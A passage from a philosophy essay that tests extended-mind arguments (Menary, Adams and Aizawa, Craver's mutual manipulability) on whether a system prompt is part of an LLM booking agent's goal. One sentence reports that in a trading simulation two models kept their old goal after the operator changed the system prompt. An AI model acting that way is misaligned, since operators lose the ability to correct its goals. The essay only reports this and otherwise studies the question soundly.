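Smart and colleagues consider a version of the story in which someone called George finds the information for Otto. Digital Andy answered that Otto's mind could still extend, and they partly agree. If George responds to Otto's requests, or watches him and anticipates what he needs, George might belong to a network that supports Otto's beliefs. But the App doesn't serve the model in this way. It receives the question, retrieves the text, calls the model and delivers the reply, so the process begins and ends with the App. They ask why the App should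 count as part of Digital Andy's extended thinking when Digital Andy could equally count as part of the App's.

The article's lead author, Paul Smart, concludes that Digital Andy isn't an extended system. According to a footnote, the text gives his views, and the authors don't all agree on how important the agency problem is or what follows from it. The conclusion is therefore not a joint position, even though Clark is a coauthor.

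The problem may not be as serious as Smart thinks. Clark and Chalmers's conditions don't require that Otto start each lookup. Much of what Inga remembers comes to her without any decision, as when a smell reminds her of her grandmother's kitchen, and nobody doubts that such memories are hers. An opponent could reply that the process that brought up the memory was at least inside Inga, while the App is outside the model.

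That reply depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Smart and colleagues first use the name for the model together with the retrieved information, but in discussing agency they use it for the model alone. If the name also covered the App and the database, the system would trigger its own lookups and the agency problem would disappear. But they could then no longer claim that anything had been extended, because the database would be an ordinary part of the system from the start.

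### A prompt that the operator supplies

The agency problem looks worse for a system prompt than for Digital Andy's passages. The App selects passages to suit the question, whereas the travel company's software inserts the same sentence before the customer has typed anything. If a system extends only by seeking outside resources, the booking agent hasn't extended into its prompt.

But making text available is different from using it. Suppose a carer puts Otto's notebook in his coat pocket every morning. The entries seem no less his, provided he still consults them during the day. The company's software resembles this carer, since it puts the sentence into the context window once, and the model's attention heads then access it each time the model computes a token. Digital Andy's App resembles a more intrusive carer, who finds the right page and holds it in front of Otto whenever somebody asks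 him a question.

Smart could point out that Digital Andy's model also attends to the passages once they are in its window, and that this didn't change his verdict. He could add that software calls the booking agent's model for every token, so even the lookups happen only because a program triggers them. This is true, but the bare model never starts anything, including the processing of the customer's question or of its own last sentence. If that keeps the prompt from being incorporated, it also rules out treating the model as an agent with goals. Anyone who grants that the booking agent has a goal must already be assuming a larger host, such as the running conversation, and the loop that calls the model is part of how a conversation runs.

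Requiring the agent to fetch its own resources also makes less sense for goals than for beliefs. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see the exhibition. An agent that had to fetch its goal would need an earlier goal to make it do so, and that goal would need another before it. The agent must therefore have some goal it didn't fetch. The same is true of people, who don't get hungry by consulting something. So the agency problem is a weak reason to doubt that a system prompt could be part of a goal, though it may be a good reason to doubt that Digital Andy's database holds its beliefs.

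### Text that the agent fetches for itself

Smart and colleagues point to systems that avoid the agency problem. In active retrieval, the model uses the probabilities of its own tokens to estimate whether it can answer well from its weights, and it retrieves outside text only when it expects to fall short. Other models decide for themselves when to search the web or use a calculator. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the software around such a model adds storage that works much like a notebook, holding logs, facts and data that the agent retrieves when relevant.

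Suppose the travel company keeps its rules, including the one about the four airlines, in a file that the booking agent opens when it needs to. The agent writes a request and the software carries it out, as George does when Otto asks him to look something up. The rule now passes Smart's test, but it may do worse on Clark and Chalmers's first condition, because the agent can choose not to open the file.

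This happened in Khan and Lipizzi's trip task, where agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once per run. Before the researchers stopped the agents from saving duplicates, every fact the agents missed was in the store but hadn't come up in that single reading. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that a fast store can be available without the agent endorsing it in Clark and Chalmers's sense. To fix this, they prefer to have code outside the model consult the store before every action, as in the experiment with repeated actions. They say that this meets the endorsement condition by construction.

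Smart reaches nearly the opposite verdict. He counts lookup by an outside program against extension, while Khan and Lipizzi think it secures extension. They disagree because Smart takes the host to be the model, and Khan and Lipizzi take it to be the whole loop, including its code. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that studies of cognition in these systems often differ in this way, since an ability that a bare model lacks may appear when other software is added. On either view, a lookup by outside code does not make the stored text part of the model itself.

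*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) sets a related condition for stores that an agent searches. An agent that can only read pages one by one has to read (*N* + 1)/2 of *N* pages on average to find an item. If the store has an index in which every entry leads to *b* others, the agent needs at most ⌈log<sub>*b*</sub> *N*⌉ + 1 readings. For 1,000 pages and *b* = 10, that is 4 readings instead of about 500. Mainen takes this gain as a sign that a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system, and not just a model with a tool.

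Adams and Aizawa would accept the gain but deny the conclusion, since a tool can greatly improve what its user does without becoming part of the user. Mainen's experiment on when models ignore their stores is more useful. He asked GPT-4o mini to find particular entries using a two-level index. When the entries were sequences of integers, it always succeeded. When they were encyclopedia facts that the model had probably seen in training, its accuracy was 90% with up to 100 entries, but 27% with 200 and 43% with 500. At 200 entries, 22 of 30 attempts used all 100,000 tokens allowed, and most attempts never opened a page of data.

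According to Mainen, the model recognized the subject and answered from its weights when it should have been reading. He concludes that a store extends a model only if the model consults it and the store is authoritative, meaning that its contents prevail over what the model already "knows". Familiar content can't be the whole explanation, because with a simpler, one-level index the same model found 100% of the encyclopedia facts at 200 entries and 90% at 500. Mainen also tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, but only on random strings, so his results don't show whether newer models bypass familiar material.

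His condition about consulting the store is close to the one Smart and colleagues reached through Inga's notebook, and Khan and Lipizzi identify it with endorsement. A system prompt automatically meets part of this condition because it is among the tokens the model processes, so the model can't leave it unopened as GPT-4o mini left the pages. But the model can still give the prompt so little weight that the model's trained habits or other text determine what it does.

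Whether the prompt is authoritative is a separate question, and Menon and colleagues' test with a contradictory user message comes close to measuring it. If the results of the trading simulation also hold for the booking agent, an agent running on GPT-5.1 will follow the company's sentence about cheap fares even when a customer tells it to book for comfort. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the customer will probably get the €240 seat.

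## Menary's reply, and arguments from feedback

Clark and Chalmers start with a person and ask whether a notebook has become part of his mind. The tests of system prompts likewise start with a language model. The philosopher Richard Menary thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Attacking The Bounds of Cognition* (2006), he defends what he calls cognitive integration, the view that inner and outer processes form a single whole. If he is right, Adams and Aizawa's objection doesn't apply to his view, because he doesn't start with a complete mind and then try to extend it to the things around it.

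### Thinking on the page

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, replies that he doesn't make the inference that Adams and Aizawa object to. That inference assumes "an already formed cognitive agent" who happens to interact with the world, and he thinks we can't understand thinkers apart from their surroundings. Adams and Aizawa had compared cognition to fire, which spreads from a match to paper but not to a steel wrecking ball, and he answers that he doesn't understand the idea of one thing extending into another. By "extended" he means that the mind is spread across brain, body and surroundings, not that thoughts move out of the head.

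Menary's own claim is the philosopher Mark Rowlands's manipulation thesis, that cognitive processes partly consist of what people physically do with structures in their environment. To find 347 × 957 by long multiplication, for example, a person works out 347 × 7 = 2,429, 347 × 50 = 17,350 and 347 × 900 = 312,300, and adds them to get 332,079, either in her head or on paper. In 2001 Adams and Aizawa said that the paper makes the task easier on her memory, but they didn't count what she does with the figures on the page as cognitive processing. Menary points out that the method and the numerals are public, and that she learned both from other people. He cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who thinks that we inherit an approximate sense of quantity, and that learning number words and symbols makes it exact. Someone multiplying in her head is then using a public procedure that she has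 internalized, and Menary sees no reason to call it thinking when she does it in her head but not when she does it on paper.

He also thinks that Adams and Aizawa can't appeal to the meaning of the figures. They accept that a thought and a written sentence can have the same content and differ only in how they get it, and he concludes that this difference can't matter to what is cognitive. That doesn't follow, because a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and that difference matters. Adams and Aizawa would still have to explain why origin matters to thinking, though.

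Menary starts from the whole, so he doesn't need the outer things to resemble the inner ones. His *Cognitive Integration and the Extended Mind* contrasts arguments from parity and coupling with a "second wave" of arguments about how inner and outer things complement each other. Unlike a brain, Otto's notebook doesn't forget the middle of a list, and on this view that difference is a reason to use it.

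Applied to prompts, his view supports a different claim from the one about the sentence and the goal. Menary says that our handling of public symbols can be cognitive, though tools aren't. He also says that the important thing is Otto's ability to write sentences down and retrieve them in any medium, and that the notebook is unimportant. For the booking agent, the important things would be the model's ability to take a goal from written instructions and its use of that ability on this occasion. The ability is in the weights. The agent would handle the sentence about cheap fares while it thinks, as someone multiplying handles figures.

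Menary's introduction to *The Extended Mind*, a collection he edited in 2010, states the reply schematically. Otto's handling of the notebook is coupled to the processes in his brain and body, and together they constitute his remembering. This doesn't make the handling part of the brain processes. Menary compares a simple neural network, where the input units are coupled to a middle layer. Nobody thinks this makes the input units part of the middle layer, but both belong to the network.

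The comparison is less helpful for language models than it looks. Nobody disputes that the units receiving the prompt are part of the model. The open question is whether the prompt's text is too, and in Menary's example that text would correspond to the input itself, which he doesn't mention.

### Aizawa's answers

Aizawa answered in *Menary (2006) on Integration and Constitution* (2011), a post on his blog, The Bounds of Cognition. He quotes Menary's statement that the integration of inner and outer vehicles and processes constitutes remembering. (A vehicle is whatever carries a piece of information, such as a written sentence or a pattern of brain activity.) Aizawa thinks "integration" is a new name for causal coupling. The representations in Otto's brain interact with the inscriptions in his notebook so that he gets to the museum, and Aizawa thinks Menary commits the same fallacy when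 he concludes that together they constitute the remembering.

He has a point about the 2006 article, where Menary says that people who share his view typically hold it because inner and outer processes are closely coordinated and causally interact. Those are causal reasons for a claim about constitution. By 2010 Menary instead makes the identity claim that certain processes spanning brain, body and surroundings are cognitive processes. He isn't inferring parthood from causation there, any more than someone who says that lightning is an electrical discharge, but both claims need evidence. Menary's evidence is mostly about how people evolve and grow up with public symbols and how learning them changes the brain. This is a real addition, though the nerve and the muscle also develop together, and neither is part of the other.

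Menary also complains that Adams and Aizawa never explain how to tell causation from constitution. In *Menary Wants A&A to Give Him a Rope* (2010), Aizawa answers that the defenders of extended cognition should explain the distinction, because they introduced it by saying that external things constitute cognitive processes. He quotes a passage from his and Adams's 2008 book, where they had already given this reply to another critic, the philosopher Susan Hurley.

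This seems fair to Menary, who does claim that handling outer symbols constitutes cognition. But anyone who says the prompt only causes the goal has the same burden, because that claim relies on the same distinction as the claim that the prompt is part of the goal. Adams and Aizawa can avoid the burden as long as they only point out that an argument is invalid.

Don Ross and James Ladyman would drop the distinction between causes and constituents. According to Menary's introduction, they argue that mature sciences such as physics and economics have no use for it, and that it rests on a picture of the world as a container full of smaller containers. They point out that water consists of groups of molecules that continually form, break up and form again, and that its wetness emerges from this activity. If they are right about cognition too, it makes no sense to ask whether a prompt is part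 of a goal or a cause of it. That would remove both the claim that the prompt is part of the goal and the objection to that claim.

### A model with nothing to read

Menary's complaint that Adams and Aizawa assume an already formed agent might seem to fit language models better than people. Otto existed before he bought a notebook, whereas a language model computes nothing until its context window contains text. So one could argue that no finished agent exists before the prompt, and that there is therefore nothing for the prompt to be merely coupled to.

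A model needs at least one token to predict the next, but software usually supplies a marker for the beginning of a text. From that marker alone, a model will go on to write something. Without its system prompt, the booking agent would still respond, because the customer's message would be in the window. The agent needs some text to do anything, but it doesn't need the sentence that sets its goal.

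A system can also need input and still be complete without it. An empty stomach has nothing to digest, but it is still a whole stomach. Food isn't part of the stomach, even though it affects how the stomach works. Protein makes the stomach release more acid, and fat makes it empty more slowly.

Menary could reply that he is talking about processes. Food isn't part of the stomach, but it takes part in digestion. Similarly, a prompt isn't part of the model but may take part in the model's activity. I think he would be right, but it doesn't follow that the prompt is part of the goal. A goal that lasts while the customer is at lunch is more like the stomach's readiness to digest than like digestion. But the stomach is ready to digest bread before any bread arrives, while the model has no particular readiness to book cheap morning flights until it gets the prompt. So the comparison with the stomach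 is a good reply to the argument from the empty window, but not to Clark's argument about text that is poised to guide action.

Menary's point is about how agents come to exist, and for a language model the nearest equivalent is training, not prompting. The weights start as random numbers and become a model of language only through exposure to an enormous amount of text. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks our surroundings transform our abilities, and Menary says it would be more accurate to speak of the surroundings extending into the agent. That is a fairly good description of training. But it applies to the training texts, whose effects are in the weights, and not to the sentence the travel company writes once the model is already formed.

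If the host of the goal is the running conversation, then the host begins with the system prompt and never existed without the sentence about cheap fares. Menary's complaint is correct for this host. But a thing's causes can also be there from the beginning without being part of it. A loaf doesn't exist before it is baked, for example, yet the oven isn't part of the loaf.

### Trained habits and learned norms

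Menary's view differs from a bare appeal to coupling in its account of norms. In *Cognitive integration*, Menary (2007) says we can't show that handling external things is a cognitive process unless we understand the norms by which we handle them. In long multiplication, for example, each new row of figures has to start one column further to the left. A pupil who forgets this gets the wrong answer, and a teacher corrects her. In the book's chapter *Development and the Transformation of Cognitive Abilities*, he says that handling external vehicles requires enforcement by social and cognitive norms.

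Language models also learn standards for handling instructions, such as obeying a sentence from the operator but not a command in a pasted advertisement. Training corrects a model when people rate its answers badly. The standards vary with the training, since models differ in whether they put the operator or the user first.

Barandiaran and Almendros's complaint that models don't generate their own norms doesn't matter here, since children don't invent long multiplication either. A more serious worry is that something can conform to a norm without following it. A pocket calculator always gets 332,079, but it isn't trying to multiply correctly and can't recognize a slip. The booking agent is somewhere between conforming and following. It may write "the 14:30 flight is cheapest", notice that 14:30 is after noon, and correct itself, which a calculator can't do. Menary's examples don't seem to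 depend on whether the agent cares about getting the answer right.

The emphasis on the body is a bigger obstacle. Menary's first starting point is that we are embodied and active in a socially constructed environment, and the cognitive systems he describes involve bodily manipulation. A language model has no hands, and the nearest it comes to manipulating symbols is writing them. A defender who wants to extend Menary's view to models therefore has to treat writing tokens as a kind of action, which departs from his view, though perhaps not by much.

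Kirchhoff (2014) argues that Menary's notion of integration, which focuses on bodily manipulation under cognitive norms, answers the charge that extended cognition commits a fallacy. He adds that accounts of mechanisms can help explain how a cognitive system gets properties from the way its parts are organized.

Kirchhoff's suggestion could supply the missing premise in the argument about prompts. On one version, a thing is part of a cognitive activity if the agent handles it under the norms of that activity. This would make the figures on the page part of the multiplication, but not the table under the page. It would also include the booking agent's system prompt, because the model has learned how to treat an operator's instructions. It would exclude the menu setting and the electricity supply, which the model hasn't learned to handle.

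When I asked you to pass the salt, you understood my request by the rules of English and acted on it by the norms of the dinner table. If that counts as handling my words under norms, then my request is part of what you did in forming the intention to pass the salt, and a premise meant to exclude such requests fails to exclude this one. If only writing, crossing out and rearranging count as handling, then my request is excluded, but so is the system prompt, which the model only reads.

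The norms also don't determine what a person is calculating for. The rules of long multiplication determine which marks on the page belong to the calculation, and they are the same whether she is checking a restaurant bill or taking an exam.

### Two robots in an empty field

In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, the computer scientists Tom Froese, Carlos Gershenson and David Rosenblueth (2013) start from the whole, as Menary does. They think of cognition as a relation between an agent and its surroundings, and say it has no location, just as the relation of being to the right of something has none. They admit that this won't persuade Adams and Aizawa, since it assumes the point in dispute. So they accept for the sake of argument that we should look at activity in the nervous system, and try to show that even this activity can partly consist of an interaction with something outside.

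They simulated two identical round robots in an empty, unlimited plane. Each robot had two motors, made a constant sound, and heard the other's sound through two sensors. A program modeled on natural selection set the robots' characteristics. In each generation, it tested 100 designs in ten trials each, with random starting positions and 300 time units per trial, and bred more from those whose robots stayed close together. The robots began with three artificial neurons each. Once they had evolved to find each other reliably, the researchers removed one neuron from each and let evolution repair the damage, then repeated this with a second neuron. To their surprise, a robot with a single neuron could still do the task. It spiraled towards the other robot until they collided, and they kept colliding.

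The single neuron matters because it can't oscillate or be chaotic on its own. Its state is one number that changes smoothly over time. Without outside influence, the number's current value determines whether it rises or falls, so it can't rise through a value and later fall back through it, and it has to settle. A system of this kind needs at least two changing quantities to oscillate, and at least three to be chaotic, meaning that it never exactly repeats itself and that tiny initial differences grow into large ones.

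When Froese and colleagues ran one of their neurons by itself, it settled at a fixed value, as it had to. When the two robots interacted, each neuron oscillated without quite repeating. From a run of 3,000 time units, they calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast nearly identical states move apart and is positive for chaos. It was 0.091 for a neuron in an interacting robot and −0.414 for an isolated one. They also estimated that describing the activity of the neuron in the interacting robot took three dimensions. In a version where the robots could pass through each other, they came to rest on the same spot and their neurons settled too.

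So a neuron in an interacting robot does something it could not do alone. Neither robot could have produced the signal by itself, and nothing else in the empty field supplied it. Froese and colleagues conclude that the interaction partly constitutes the neuron's activity and doesn't merely cause it. They quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who says the coupling-constitution fallacy is a fallacy only when the coupling is linear, which roughly means that the effects add up.

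I don't think the conclusion follows. A single pendulum on a rigid rod swings regularly, and it also has too few changing quantities for chaos. If someone hangs a second pendulum from the end of the first, both can swing chaotically. The lower rod is part of the double pendulum, but the upper rod's chaotic motion still belongs to the upper rod, and the lower rod's pull is one of the causes of that motion.

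Froese and colleagues partly accept this. They describe earlier work by Randall Beer, who made a network of two neurons chaotic by driving it with a regular wave from outside. Such a network can't be chaotic by itself. Froese and colleagues deny that the wave was part of Beer's system, because the network had no influence on it. So something can make otherwise impossible behavior possible and still be only a cause, not a part of the system, and their case depends on the influence running both ways. Adams and Aizawa's thermostat example had already shown that two-way influence isn't enough.

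The researchers didn't search systematically for other solutions, so they don't know how typical this one is, and they don't expect every pair of simple systems to behave this way.

### Text that the agent can't change

Froese and colleagues include a process in a system only if it enables at least one other process in the system and at least one other process in the system enables it. Menary similarly requires inner and outer processes to constrain each other over time. If a diary merely prompts someone's memory, he says, it would be a mistake to conclude that the diary is part of her memory. He quotes Clark's example of a dancer whose movements influence her partner's while she responds to his.

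A fixed system prompt fails both tests. The model draws on the sentence about cheap fares throughout the conversation but never alters it, so the sentence is in the same position as Beer's wave. These arguments are among the most sympathetic to counting outer things as parts of a mind, yet taken literally they exclude the ordinary system prompt.

But the weights fail in the same way. They shape every step of the conversation, and nothing in the conversation changes them. If that were enough to exclude something, the booking agent's trained disposition to follow instructions wouldn't belong to the agent, which nobody believes. The connection strengths in the simulated robots' networks also stay the same throughout a trial, and Froese and colleagues clearly regard them as belonging to the robots. A rule about which processes belong to a system doesn't determine whether the fixed things that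 shape those processes belong to it too. So the lack of feedback means that this argument can't be used to include the prompt, but it is a poor reason for excluding the prompt.

### Text that the agent writes for itself

Suppose the customer now wants to send twelve colleagues to Lisbon over several days, and the booking agent keeps a plan in a file. It writes "Four seats on Thursday, eight on Friday." Then it searches, finds that Friday's cheap fares are gone, and changes the line to "Ten on Thursday, two on Friday." It books the ten seats, then opens the file again the next morning and continues from the plan.

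The plan shapes what the agent does, and the agent changes the plan in response to what it finds out. Because the influence runs both ways, the plan meets Froese and colleagues' rule and Menary's requirement. Unlike the system prompt, it also meets the condition of past endorsement, because the agent wrote it, and it avoids Smart's agency problem.

Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, treats integration as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including information flow, reliability, trust, individualization and transformation. This allows us to compare the two texts without deciding whether either is part of the agent's cognitive system. The plan is more integrated on information flow, which goes in both directions, and on individualization, since the agent wrote it for its own task. The system prompt is more integrated on reliability,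 because it is always in the context window, while the agent may forget to open the plan file. Neither text transforms the model itself, since the weights don't change.

In his introduction, Menary says that a spider's prey-catching system consists of the spider and its web together. The web may last only a day, but the spider's capacity to build, maintain and use webs is lasting. A booking agent's plan is much like the web, because it is temporary, and the agent can repair or replace it. A system prompt is more like a web that somebody else has put up.

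However, although the web is part of how the spider catches flies, it isn't part of the spider's hunger, or of whatever in the spider makes it try to catch them. Menary's arguments are about activities such as remembering, multiplying and catching. They might persuade us that a plan in a file is part of the booking agent's pursuit of cheap seats, but the goal of that pursuit could still be somewhere other than the file.

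Feedback doesn't turn coupling into constitution either. In a game of chess, each player's plan keeps changing in response to the other's moves, and neither plan would make sense without the other. Both plans are parts of the game, but Black's plan isn't part of White's, since Black's plan is to stop White's. Two-way influence can help show that two things belong to one system, but as we saw with the payment service, belonging to one system isn't enough to make one thing part of the other.

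There is a better argument for the plan. "Ten on Thursday, two on Friday" states a smaller goal that serves the larger one. This smaller goal isn't in the weights or the system prompt, and by the next morning the software may have dropped the earlier messages from the context window to save space. The file is then the only place where the goal exists, and what the agent does next depends on the file's contents. This is Clark's argument from poise again, and it is as strong here as anywhere, but it doesn't depend on feedback. It would apply equally if a colleague at the travel company had written the line.

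The feedback does support the claim that the smaller goal is the agent's own. The agent formed it, checks it against what it finds, and gives it up when it no longer works. Someone who doubts that a goal typed in by the travel company could belong to the agent has less reason to doubt that this one does.

The texts that most plausibly count as integrated therefore tend to be about means rather than goals. The agent rewrites its plan whenever prices change, but it keeps looking for the cheapest fares that arrive before noon, because the system prompt sets that goal and the agent doesn't revise the prompt. This division isn't strict. In the trading simulation, two of the models kept to their old goal after the system prompt had changed, apparently because of the record of their own earlier steps.

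### Constitution over time

Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein, who made the objection about air conditioners with Mirko Farina, make a different argument from the fact that thinking takes time. In the standard examples of constitution, something is part of a whole at a single moment, as flour is part of a loaf, whereas causes usually come before their effects. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein argue that a cognitive process isn't constituted at a single moment, because its parts unfold one after another and influence each other as they do. They conclude that we can't separate causal relations from constitutive ones as neatly as Adams and Aizawa suppose. Menary is more conventional on this point. He thinks any account of a system's history must leave room for an account of how its components work together at a given time.

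Their idea is partly right. The opening bars of a musical performance affect how the musicians play the later ones, and they are also part of the performance. Similarly, the system prompt comes first and influences everything after it, but that doesn't rule it out as part of the agent's goal. If we think of the goal as something that unfolds through the conversation, the model's reading of the sentence about cheap fares could be its first stage.

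But many other things come before the music and affect it, such as rehearsals and ticket sales. We leave them out because we know what a performance is and when one starts, but we are less clear about when a goal starts. The booking agent's goal might start when the model processes the system prompt, when the employee picks "cheapest before noon" from the menu, or when her manager emails her the instruction.

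## Testing for constitution by intervention, on prompts and on weights

Finding out which cells are part of a monkey's sense of touch is much the same problem as finding out what belongs to the booking agent's goal. Many things affect how well a monkey can compare two vibrations, including its blood supply, and not all of them are part of the comparing. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, describes how two groups of experimenters found some cells that are part of it. In the 1960s, Mountcastle and colleagues vibrated the skin of awake monkeys and recorded from single neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. Some neurons fired exactly in time with the vibration. In 1998, Romo and colleagues trained monkeys to report which of two vibrations was faster, then replaced one of the vibrations with an electric current applied directly to neurons of this kind.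 The monkeys did just as well as before.

### Mutual manipulability

Mountcastle's group changed what the monkey was sensing and watched the neurons, while Romo's group changed the neurons and watched the monkey. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver turned this pair of strategies into a general test for parts, which he called mutual manipulability. Something's activity is part of what a whole system does if it meets three conditions:

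1. The thing is part of the system.
2. Some change to the thing's activity changes what the system does.
3. Some change to what the system does changes the thing's activity.

Experiments on the second condition are "bottom-up", and experiments on the third are "top-down".

Kaplan brought the test into the debate about extended minds because it doesn't require anyone to say what makes a process cognitive. He also hoped it would exclude things that merely affect a mind, and so prevent cognitive bloat, which Gillett and colleagues (2022) call a major concern in the debate.

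The test does exclude some of these things. In one experiment, people who had learned to reach for targets in normal gravity became less accurate at about twice and half its strength, so gravity passes the bottom-up half of the test. But reaching doesn't change gravity, so Kaplan classes it as a background condition. He says the same of the wall that a gecko climbs. Raising the wall's surface energy improves the gecko's grip, but the grip has no measurable effect on the wall. A bluefin tuna, by contrast, makes small whirlpools with its tail and uses them to accelerate. Changing the whirlpools would change how the tuna swims, and swimming changes the whirlpools, so Kaplan accepts them as parts of its propulsion.

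Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook passes too. Changing the address in it would send Otto to a different street, and Otto rewrites his notebook as he does tasks that need memory. But the second half of this argument doesn't quite fit the museum story. Otto doesn't change the entry about 53rd Street when he looks it up, so Kaplan has shown at most that the notebook as a whole passes.

### Objections to the test

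Michael Baumgartner and Wendy Wilutzky think no experiment could do what Kaplan wants. Their paper *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?* (2017) discusses a study he uses, in which Ballard and colleagues asked people to copy a pattern of colored blocks on a screen. People kept glancing back at the pattern instead of memorizing it. When they had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen, they took about three times as long. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the remembering.

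Craver's test relies on clean interventions, which change one thing and affect anything else only through that thing. If the eye movements are part of the copying, the copying can't cause them, since a whole doesn't cause its own parts. The copying also can't change unless at least one of its parts changes. So an experimenter who tells someone to start copying changes the copying and at least one of its parts by separate routes. Baumgartner and Wilutzky call such an intervention "fat-handed". It isn't clean, so a true part can never meet the third condition. Taken literally, the test implies that thinking has no parts, inside the brain or outside it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky take this as a reason to relax the test.

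On the relaxed version, an intervention may change two things directly if one of them makes up the other. But then an experimenter can't tell whether her intervention is permitted until she knows whether the eye movements make up the copying, which is what she was trying to find out. The copying and the eye movements could also be separate things with a common cause, which would explain the same results. Baumgartner and Wilutzky conclude that experiments can refute a claim that something is a part but can't establish one. To establish one, we have to compare the explanations on other grounds. Parthood would explain why nobody ever manages to change one without the other, and it predicts that nobody will. The common-cause explanation is simpler. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* describes the resulting account, "no de-coupling", on which we infer constitution because it best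 explains why the two can't be separated.

In *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, Beate Krickel argues that using Kaplan's test commits the coupling-constitution fallacy because the test leaves out Craver's first condition. For example, tiredness makes people sleep and sleep makes them less tired, but neither is part of the other. Krickel restores the condition in a weak form, which requires only that the part occur within the region of space and time that the whole behavior occupies.

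Krickel thinks the test still admits too much. When people copy a pattern of blocks, holding their arms still would disrupt the copying, and a different pattern would make their arms move differently. Arm movements therefore pass the test, but no one thinks memory extends into the arms. She proposes keeping only the parts that occur in every version of the task. This excludes arm movements, because people can describe the pattern aloud instead of building it. She doesn't know whether the eye movements would also be excluded if people copied the pattern by touch. Gestures may be a better case for extended cognition, because people seem to gesture while solving many kinds of spatial problems.

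Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer the complaint about fat hands by pointing out that a mechanism works in stages, and that experimenters intervene on one stage and measure another. In their example, a roundworm backs away when something touches its head. If an experimenter disables a certain neuron and then touches the worm, it doesn't reverse. If she stimulates the neuron without touching the worm, it reverses anyway. If she touches the worm and records from the neuron, the neuron fires. Together, these results show that the neuron's firing comes causally between the touch and the reversal, provided the firing is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, in all three experiments. Otherwise, she might show that a touch makes the neuron fire in bursts and that a steady artificial signal makes the worm reverse, without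 showing that the bursts do. Craver and colleagues think that to be part of a process is to lie causally between its beginning and its end.

*Rethinking interlevel experiments* objects that this saves the test by giving up what it was meant to test for, because constitution has no content of its own if a part is only something through which a cause has its effect. Craver and colleagues place the touch and the reversal outside the process between them, so parthood also depends on where a process begins and ends, which matters a great deal for prompts.

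### The test on the sentence about cheap fares

None of these philosophers discuss prompts, but their test is easy to apply to the booking agent. We can take the process to begin when the customer asks for a flight to Lisbon and end when the agent books one.

In the bottom-up half of the test, an engineer changes the system prompt and checks which flights the agent books. Swapping in the sentence about comfort changes what the agent pursues, and deleting only "before noon" would make it book the €60 flight. These effects are specific, which distinguishes the sentence from the electricity supply. Krickel discusses a proposal by Hewitson, Kaplan and Sutton to use this kind of specificity to tell parts from background conditions. Stopping someone's heart stops her from completing words in a psychology experiment, but no adjustment to her heartbeat would make her choose particular words. Likewise,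 cutting the power stops the agent from booking anything, but no change in the voltage would make it prefer wide seats.

In the top-down half of the test, the customer's request starts the agent working, and the engineer checks whether the prompt's activity changes. The result depends on what she counts as the prompt's activity.

If she means the prompt's content, the sentence fails this half of the test, because its content is the same before, during and after the booking. Baumgartner and Wilutzky read Craver as saying that a thing is a part only if it passes both halves, and on that reading the sentence isn't part of the agent's pursuit of cheap fares. Craver and colleagues say this reading is mistaken. On their account, something that passes both halves is a part, something that fails both isn't, and the test is inconclusive for something that passes only one, as the sentence does.

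Kaplan is less consistent. He says that we can't conclude from a failure that something isn't a part, but he then excludes the wall because the gecko fails to change it. If we follow his practice, the sentence is a background condition like the wall, but his stated rule leaves open whether the sentence is a part.

The engineer might instead count the model's reading of the sentence as the sentence's activity. This does change while the agent works. The attention heads may give "before noon" a lot of weight when the model compares arrival times and very little when it thanks the customer. In the other direction, if the engineer stopped the heads from using the sentence, the agent would presumably lose its preference for cheap morning flights. She could also strengthen their use of the sentence and see whether an agent wavering under complaints about cramped seats went back to the €95 flight.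 These are only predictions. The grid-world researchers came close when they changed the model's moves by copying activations from one run into another, but they changed the goal's location, not the goal itself.

If the predictions are right, the reading of the sentence passes both halves. The menu setting fails both, because once the conversation has begun, nobody reads it and changing it has no effect on the booking in progress. My request for the salt is over by the time you reach for it, and you don't keep consulting my words unless you replay them in your head. So this version of the test excludes the setting and the request, two of the things that the missing premise in the argument about prompts had to exclude, for a reason that has nothing to do with prompts.

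However, although the test may show that reading the sentence is part of the agent's pursuit of cheap fares, it doesn't show that the sentence itself is. Similarly, in the study of block copying, eye movements pass the test but the pattern on the screen doesn't. Krickel uses the same point to rule out the claim that perception includes the objects we perceive. Changing an object changes what we see, but changing what we see doesn't change the object. The model does the reading, so Adams and Aizawa could accept the result for the same reason they could accept a claim about activations.

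The model also reads the price lists, so its reading of them passes the test too. Krickel's extra condition helps distinguish the lists from the sentence about cheap fares, because the lists change each Friday while the agent reads the same sentence every time. The sentence therefore seems closer to the agent's general pursuit of cheap fares than any particular price does, as we would expect.

The test can also miss a part when another part can do the same job. Craver and colleagues mention that a person can regulate the salt balance of her blood with one kidney, so an experimenter who removes the other may see no effect, though both kidneys are parts of the mechanism. The text of the sentence and the keys and values that the model has stored for it are redundant in a similar way. Either alone can keep the agent looking for cheap fares, so the engineer has to remove both to end the disposition.

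She can get a clearer answer about the state that guides a single choice. The text affects that choice only through the stored numbers, so if she holds those numbers fixed, she can change the text without changing the choice. By Baumgartner and Wilutzky's standard, separating the two this way can refute a claim of constitution. The result is therefore evidence that the text isn't part of the momentary state, but the text could still be part of the lasting disposition, which can survive on the text alone.

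### The same test on the weights

The weights pass the bottom-up half, because an engineer can change what the agent pursues by changing them. Like the system prompt, they stay fixed while the agent works, so they fail the top-down half if we consider only their values. They pass if we consider how the model uses them, because the customer's request affects what each weight contributes to the result.

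| Candidate for a part | Does changing it change what kind of fare the agent pursues? | Does the booking change its content? | Does the booking change how the model uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence about cheap fares | Yes | No | Yes |
| The weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent's own plan file | Yes, for the smaller goals in it | Yes | Yes |
| The menu setting, once the conversation has begun | No | No | No |
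| The electricity supply | No, except by stopping the agent | No | Yes, because the chips draw more power |

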